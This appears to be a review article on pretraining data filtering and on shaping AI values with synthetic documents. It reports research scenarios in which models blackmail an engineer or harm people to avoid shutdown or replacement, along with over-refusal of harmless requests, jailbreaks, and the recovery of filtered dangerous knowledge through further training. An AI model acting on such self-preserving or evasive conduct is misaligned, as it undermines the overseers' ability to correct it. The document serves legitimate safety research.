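Like a compute multiplier, the slowdown stays constant only if the exponents γ_f and γ_b are equal. Rathi and Radford found that filtering lowers the exponent on medical text, so the slowdown grows with compute. For example, if γ_f were 60% of γ_b, 100 times more compute would multiply the slowdown by 6.3. If the filtered model stopped improving at medicine, the slowdown would rise in proportion to compute.

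*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same widening gap in its own filtering runs and offers an explanation. Small models improve on a specialist subject mostly by getting better at language in general, which they can learn from any text. As models grow, more of their improvement comes from the specialist text itself, which filtering removes.

This probably happens for the same reason that quality filters become less useful as compute grows. A larger model can learn from more of the data in its pool, so junk harms it less and it loses more when medical text is missing.

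The trend may not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. This is more plausible because Gu, Lyu and colleagues found that the share of training text a model needs to start learning rare facts falls as the model grows.

### Weapons-related text

Two teams have filtered text closer to the dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the DCLM collection. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological threats, and measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts designed as a harmless proxy for it.

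The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a final stage that used better text. A weaker version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier and dropped only 5% of that stage's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training. The filtered models repeated a little of their data to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so a shorter run can't explain the results.

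Both filters reduced accuracy to about chance when the model had to judge complete answers instead of choosing a letter. With ordinary multiple choice, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one, but the drop was smaller. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for guessing among listed options. They found no loss of ability outside biology.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pre-training data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance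 fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

This is a much weaker result than the near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model had little of the capability to begin with. The drop itself is well established, since each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Chen, Tucker and colleagues don't give a slowdown figure and describe the model only as medium-sized, so we can't tell how the effect would change with compute.

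The researchers also compared six classification methods on test documents. A large model with written instructions was the most accurate, slightly ahead of a small fine-tuned one. But when they added the large model as a second check, the trained model's harmful knowledge increased slightly. They suspect that the test documents, which were synthetic, differ too much from real web pages. Testing a classifier on labeled documents is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the data it filters.

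Over-filtering mainly weakens the model in neighbouring subjects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues saw this in ordinary chemistry and biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports a compute penalty of 7% even for a weak filter, because removing biology also weakens the model in related subjects.

### Viral proteins

Protein language models learn to predict hidden parts of an amino acid sequence from the rest. Researchers use them to design and analyse proteins, and often publish the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all on about 315 billion tokens. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the database.

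The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins again grew with model size. One test measures the rank correlation between a model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 on viral proteins without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by 0.23 with or without filtering. The filtered model's loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size.

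These results are good evidence that the widening gap is not specific to English text, since the data, model type and training objective all differ from Rathi and Radford's. But Maiwald and colleagues trained one model per setting, and one family of viruses accounts for most of the largest model's loss in performance. Filtering reduced that model's performance much less on some other families.

A narrower filter produced most of the gap in loss. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries made the gap only 1.6 times as large.

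### What a model learns without the examples

The strongest challenge to filtering comes from *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026). They withheld the training data for individual skills and measured how much of each skill models learned from the remaining data. Most of their experiments use chess models, which predict the next move from the record of a game. The main skill they withheld was responding to check, which a player has to do in about 7% of positions.

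They kept the moves in the text but trained the model to predict only a fraction f of the replies to check. They then compared models at the same background loss, the loss on all other positions, to separate the missing examples from general progress. The odds of a legal reply at a given position, compared with those of a model trained on every reply, were multiplied by

(f + τ)/(1 + τ)

where τ is the contribution of the rest of the data, measured relative to the contribution of the skill's own examples. As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.014:

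| Share of replies kept | Odds multiplied by, early (τ = 0.15) | Odds multiplied by, late (τ = 0.014) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.014 |

The gap widens as the model improves, as Rathi and Radford found, but it widens far more when the filter removes every example. If 30% of the examples remain, the filtered model's odds can never fall below 0.3 times the full model's. This may partly explain why token filtering produced a much larger slowdown than document filtering, which leaves scattered medical sentences in place.

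The formula worked without fitted constants for check in chess and for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter language model. For six other skills, its errors were larger, and Marosi and Antal had to fit extra constants.

The claim in the title rests partly on chess models trained only on games without a check. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. This result is impressive, but it excludes illegal moves. In the related experiment with f = 0, a model had learned to judge which replies were good but not that it had to respond to the check. It gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

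Some skills barely appeared after filtering, but a model can score very low on a skill and still be close to acquiring it. A model of molecular strings, trained without the symbols that close a ring of atoms, gave the correct closing symbol a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the data included these symbols again, the probability was 0.36.

### How quickly a filtered model catches up

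Marosi and Antal filtered replies to check out of the training data for chess models, then put them back. The models then reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3% to 8% counting the steps used to restart training. To test whether the models were just quicker to learn in general, Marosi and Antal made up a false rule by shuffling the labels of the moves. New models learned it as easily as the true rule, but models that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the false rule as for the true one.

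Their test closest to a real filter involved Rust, a programming language. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text with Rust documents cut to 3% of their usual share, then continued on unfiltered text. At the start of this second stage, the model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. The table shows how much training it took to close the gap, relative to what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch:

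| Share of the gap closed | Training tokens after Rust returned | All Rust tokens, including those before the return |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 13% | 18% |

The last column is a fairer measure of how far general progress had replaced Rust examples, because it counts the roughly 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter let through and the model learned from. By that measure, the model needed between an eighth and a quarter of the usual Rust text, which is a large saving but not a fiftyfold one. Experiments with no leftover examples support the larger saving in smaller models. Of 12 models with 20 to 300 million parameters, each trained with no text from one domain (astronomy, Rust or Chinese), 11 closed half of the gap with 2% to 8% of the domain text that an unfiltered model had needed.

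Catching up on vocabulary also restored the filtered model's practical skill in Rust. Its code compiled 18% of the time when Rust returned to the training data, and 37% of the time after another 500 million tokens of general text. The unfiltered model's rate fell from 45% to 41% over this stage.

The 7-billion-parameter model was trained only briefly, on about 3.9 billion tokens (estimated from the batch size and number of steps), or roughly half a token per parameter. This was less than 1% of the training in *Deep Ignorance*, and it took less compute than Rathi and Radford used for their largest model. There was only one filtered run. It remains unknown how quickly a fully trained model of this size would catch up.

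### Whether the findings conflict

Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective with scale, and Marosi and Antal conclude that withheld capabilities become easier to regain. Both can be true because the slowdown describes a model while the data are missing, whereas the training needed to catch up is measured after the data return. Marosi and Antal argue that the same general progress produces both trends. A better model gains more from text on a subject, so it falls further behind without that text, but it also needs fewer examples to learn the subject later.

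The studies seem to disagree more directly about whether larger models take more or less training to catch up. Much of this comes from what they count as catching up:

| Experiment | Target | Unit | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | Match an unfiltered model of the same size | Share of pre-training, which is longer for larger models | Falls with size |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | Match an unfiltered model of the same size | Compute, after equally long pre-training | Rises with size |
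| Marosi and Antal, single skills | Reach a fixed level of skill | Share of the tokens needed from scratch | Falls as models improve |
| Marosi and Antal, filtered documents | Close half of the gap | Share of the domain tokens needed from scratch | No clear trend |

The unfiltered model improves with size, so matching it gets harder. Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger models learned faster from each step of further training but had a wider gap to close. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, pre-training was about 30 times as long for the largest model as for the smallest, so the share could fall even if the number of tokens rose.

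For preventing misuse, the fixed level of capability is usually the more relevant target. A developer cares whether a model can help with something dangerous, and the capability needed for that does not rise when a better unfiltered model appears. On this measure, the evidence suggests that filtering gives less lasting protection as models improve. O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, similarly wrote on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as capabilities improve.

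### How long the protection lasts

Filtering still lasts longer than removing knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models withstood further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards tested. Marosi and Antal found that chess models that had never learned to answer check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn to do so as models that had learned and then lost the skill. Rathi and Radford found that filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size.

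Filtering gives modest protection in absolute terms. Those 300 million tokens are 0.055% of what the *Deep Ignorance* models trained on. The largest protein model regained its lost performance with at most 0.4% of its original training compute, which Maiwald and colleagues value at under $80. That figure excludes the work of finding suitable data. Most protein sequences are public, but good text on a dangerous subject may be much harder to collect, so O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a larger obstacle than compute for such subjects.

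A filtered model can also get the removed information from text in its prompt, without further training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions they could not answer from memory. A model with a search tool could therefore recover much of what its developer removed. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of the subject reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses they tried withstood both further training and supplied text. A developer who keeps the weights private can limit both by controlling who may train the model and which documents its tools can reach, but loses that control once the weights are public.

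O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for behaviour as it does for knowledge. Models trained on data without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because few documents contain them, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text.

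## Shaping a model's values through pre-training data

If an unwanted behaviour can arise from almost any text, deleting the documents that display it may not stop a model from learning it. A developer can instead add documents that show the wanted behaviour, or keep the unwanted text and label it, so that the model learns both behaviours but the developer can steer it towards the wanted one.

A model's values here are the preferences that show in its answers and actions, such as whether it would deceive its operators to avoid a shutdown. Researchers call a model aligned when these preferences match its developer's intentions and misaligned when they don't. Developers mostly shape values in post-training, when they turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on judgements of its answers. By then the model has already learned from a lot of text about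 AI, including stories and warnings about machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes misalignment self-fulfilling, so that a model trained on descriptions of bad AI behaviour behaves badly when a prompt tells it that it is an AI.

### What a model learns from each approach

Suppose 10% of the replies in a collection of forum threads are insults, and a classifier flags four in five of them and nothing else. Removing the flagged replies lowers the share of insults to 2.2%.

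Labelling uses the same classifier, but puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each reply instead of deleting any. The model learns to predict each kind of reply after its own marker, so it also learns what insults look like. The developer then supplies the "good" marker whenever the model is in use. Because the insults the classifier missed are also marked "good", a model that had learned the data perfectly would still produce insults 2.2% of the time.

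Adding polite replies only dilutes the insults. To reduce the share of insults to 2.2% this way, the developer would have to add 3.6 times as much text as the original collection contains. Adding text nevertheless had by far the largest effect in the experiments of Tice and colleagues, even though this arithmetic makes it look like the weakest method.

### Adding examples of good AI behaviour

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens from the DCLM collection, then on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, which used longer and better documents. The models differed in the text about AI that they trained on.

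For one model, a blocklist removed most of this text. It dropped any document with a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The list flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which were replaced by repeating some of the remaining text. Tice and colleagues designed the list to miss as little as possible, so it also removed harmless text, presumably including pages about electrical transformers.

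Other models trained on additional synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. Language models wrote these in formats such as news articles, research papers and stories. Each document described an AI system in a high-stakes situation, what it chose to do and why it rejected the alternative. In one set the AI always made the aligned choice, and in the other it always made the misaligned one.

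The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action would always help an AI pursue its own goals. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers averaged the results over four wordings and both orders of the options, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time.

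Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, but none of the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after identical post-training:

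| Training data | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Filtered, plus aligned examples | 4% | 4% | 16% | 13% |

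On the article questions, adding good examples lowered the share of misaligned answers by 36 percentage points before post-training and 22 points after it. Filtering lowered the share by 14 points before post-training and 4 points after it. After post-training, combining the two methods was no better than adding good examples alone.

The dilution arithmetic probably doesn't apply here because web text rarely describes an AI deciding whether to resist a shutdown. Documents that make up 1% of all tokens can therefore account for most of what a model learns about that decision. Filtering has the opposite effect and reduces what the model learns about it. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model knew little about how an AI might behave in such situations, whether well or badly.

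The misaligned examples had a less predictable effect. They raised the misaligned share slightly on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones, and after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one. But when the misaligned examples appeared only during midtraining, the share on article questions rose to 67% and was still 45% after post-training. Misaligned examples may therefore help or harm depending on when they appear in training, although each condition had only one training run.

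Good examples also worked when added late in training. An extra stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic, cut the misaligned share to 1% before post-training and 15% after it. The 15% is close to the 13% from spreading 5.5 billion synthetic tokens throughout training. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing model with about a tenth of the synthetic text.

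The average score on seven ability benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% with good examples throughout training and 47% with good examples late in training. Some of the difference may be noise, since Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat runs and measure how much scores vary.

### How closely the tests resemble the added documents

Documents chosen to match a benchmark can raise the score on that benchmark far more than they improve a model in general, and these documents were written for the test scenarios. The good examples worked just as well on the textbook questions, but this is only a partial check because the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same risks. A model that always chose the option that defers to human oversight would probably answer most of them correctly.

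The aligned answer is also easy to spot. Tice and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when asked to answer as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI. They took this as evidence that the questions are valid. The results also suggest that the questions mostly measure which character a model adopts, rather than its judgement in hard cases.

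Text that resembled the test less had much less effect. Tice and colleagues tried adding classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion and, separately, stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did far worse than the targeted documents, and they concede that the main reason may be how closely the targeted documents resembled the test. They also suggest that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may be unable to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

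Other tests also suggest that the effect is narrow. Scores for broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness hardly changed. The good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. All the models became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, whatever their pre-training data.

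The shift at least lasted through harmless further training. The models' share of misaligned responses barely changed after post-training, even with another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small amount of text can set a model's expectations about AI in the situations the text describes, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent with real tools.

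### Reasons to keep bad text

Researchers have similar reasons to doubt that toxic text should be removed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that including some toxic text in pre-training made toxicity easier to suppress later. Tice and colleagues' explanation for such results is that toxic text helps the model form a clear internal representation of toxicity, which later training can then act on.

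Filtering toxic text out of pre-training data also makes models worse at recognising it, as Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. A model that moderates a forum needs this ability, even if it should never write toxic text itself.

These findings don't carry over to dangerous knowledge, which developers usually want a model not to have. When shaping conduct, they want the model to understand different behaviours and choose reliably between them. A model can learn to recognise an insult and never use one, but once it has learned how to make a weapon, it holds the information the developer wanted to withhold. Rathi and Radford even found that models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions more easily.

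### Labelling text and commenting on it

Labelling is meant to let a model understand bad text without producing it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this method, which they call conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A scoring rule marks each piece of training text as good or bad, and the developer always supplies the good marker when the model is used. Anyone who can choose the marker can ask for the bad text, so the method offers little protection once a model's weights are public.

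*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines labelling with other methods. As described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), the approach filters web text, rewrites unsafe documents as safer narratives, adds examples of refusals and moral education, and tags harmful content with a special token. The finished models, called SafeLM, include all of these changes, so we can't tell from them how much the tags contribute.

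Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a harmful answer) than their own models, but it also refused 33% of harmless requests. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's pre-trained model, the resulting model refused only 17% of harmless requests but resisted fewer jailbreaks than SafeLM. Much of SafeLM's caution therefore came from its post-training rather than its pre-training data.

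Their own method replaces the label with a short first-person reflection. A language model wrote one for each selected document, judging the content by a constitution, a written statement of the values the assistant should have. The researchers inserted the reflection at a random point in the document, after a marker that later introduces the assistant's replies in conversation. They did this for every document that a classifier rated harmful and for an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of all documents. The reflections added only 0.55% to the training tokens.

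They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with reflections from the start, only in midtraining, at both stages or not at all. Another model got no reflections and learned nothing from the harmful documents, which imitates a filter. All then had the same post-training, on conversations in the style of the reflections. The results depended on the test:

- On two-choice moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, the model with reflections from the start chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Reflections in midtraining alone brought no improvement.
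- On jailbreaks, all the models with reflections did better than both the ordinary and the filtered model, and midtraining alone was enough.

This is a more independent test of values than the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, because nobody wrote the training text with these dilemmas in mind. It still measures which of two options a model gives a higher probability. Minder and colleagues chose this measure because small models often hedge or refuse in free-form answers.

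A smaller experiment kept the reflections but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents. That model followed the constitution hardly better than one trained without reflections. This supports the case for keeping harmful documents in the training data, since the reflections seem to work best when the model also learns from the documents they discuss.

Most of the benefit on the moral dilemmas disappeared with ordinary post-training data, and keeping it required post-training conversations that matched the style of the reflections. The resistance to jailbreaks was fragile in all the models, and changing the marker before the assistant's reply was enough to break it. After further training on chemistry texts, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in one safety example from the original post-training for every 20 chemistry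 texts prevented this.

### What laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most about using such documents in its own products. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training, and in January 2026 it published the full constitution, which is over 35,000 tokens long.

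*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses it. Claude models wrote many documents discussing the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The researchers trained a pre-trained model on these and then on ordinary conversations. Their main test was a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The best mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

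Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude.

Stories helped here but not in Tice and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Anthropic's models are probably much larger, and because its stories describe the characters' reasoning and feelings, which may hold more usable information than a novel with a friendly robot. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter.

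Kutasov and colleagues found that conversations were a more efficient tool than documents. On a related group of tests, 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely imitated the tests, and reduced misaligned behaviour almost to zero. They report that the methods' effects add to one another, and that Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

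In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues show how documents can change what a model learns from later examples. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on documents explaining the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

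The same method worked on a more serious test, in which a model acting as a company's email agent could harm people to avoid being replaced. Training on both documents and example conversations reduced the rate of misaligned behavior from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Using either alone reduced it much less. But when the second model was trained on many more examples that included written reasoning, it did about as well without the documents.

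McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, finetuned a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash with only part of its post-training on similar documents. These were invented forum threads, emails and papers from a world in which Gemini already has the desired traits.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) follows up the work of Tice and colleagues, with less encouraging results. The effects of midtraining tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning, and the models showed no clear improvement on more realistic tests in conversation or with tools.

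### When later training overrides the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the conditions in which such documents fail. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. One group of models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. All the models then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the models could not learn from the examples alone which motive to adopt.

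When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite 190 million tokens of charter documents. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so questions about its values would not have revealed the change.

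They also left two of the charter's rules out of the examples. The documents raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing an AI applying them. This matters because developers want documents to cover situations they have no examples for.

Evidence on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, appears to conflict. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents persisted through it. In the trading experiment, the charter documents made a difference of 34 percentage points after training on examples but only 8 after one form of reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which reinforces the documents' effect, while the trading tasks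 rewarded choices that fitted either motive. The effect may last only as long as later training reinforces it, or at least doesn't favour something else.

Baines and colleagues note that they ran most conditions once and copied public methods, and that companies may have better ones. The trading world is also artificial. But real post-training data come from many sources, and a developer would struggle to guarantee that fewer than 2% of the examples reward the wrong motive.

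### Model size and the missing scaling law

Few of these findings come from comparisons across model sizes:

| Study | Model sizes | What changed with size |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Not tested |
| Minder and colleagues | 1.7 and 3 billion | The benefit of early reflections grew on harder tests but not on jailbreaks |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | 8 billion for cheese, 32 billion for the email agent | No comparison on the same test |
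| Baines and colleagues | 4 to 110 billion | Documents had no effect at 4 billion; from 12 billion up they did, but conflicting examples could override them |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Two classes of Claude model, sizes not public | No systematic comparison |

Larger tests are becoming easier. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) proposes training a pre-trained model on the new documents, then adding the resulting change in its parameters to the finished model. This avoids repeating post-training, but only approximates the result of full retraining. The paper applies the method to models with up to 284 billion parameters and includes a test with constitution documents.

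None of these studies fits a scaling law for values, which Tice and colleagues list as an open problem. Fitting a curve with a floor, a coefficient and an exponent takes at least three model sizes, and checking it takes more, but Minder and colleagues had only two. They also trained the larger model on five times as much data, so the separate effects of model size and data are unknown. Another difficulty is that when only 1% of answers are misaligned, there is almost no room to see further improvement. A law would probably have to predict the probability a model gives to the misaligned answer instead, similar to how researchers use loss on the correct answer to compare small models.

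Small proxy runs can mislead here as well. On the moral dilemmas, early reflections improved the smaller model by only about 2 points, compared with 18 for the larger one, which used about nine times the compute. A developer who had tried the method only at the smaller size would probably have dropped it.

How much text a larger run needs is also uncertain, because some effects of training documents seem to depend on their number rather than their share of the data. In Anthropic's experiments, the blackmail rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens.
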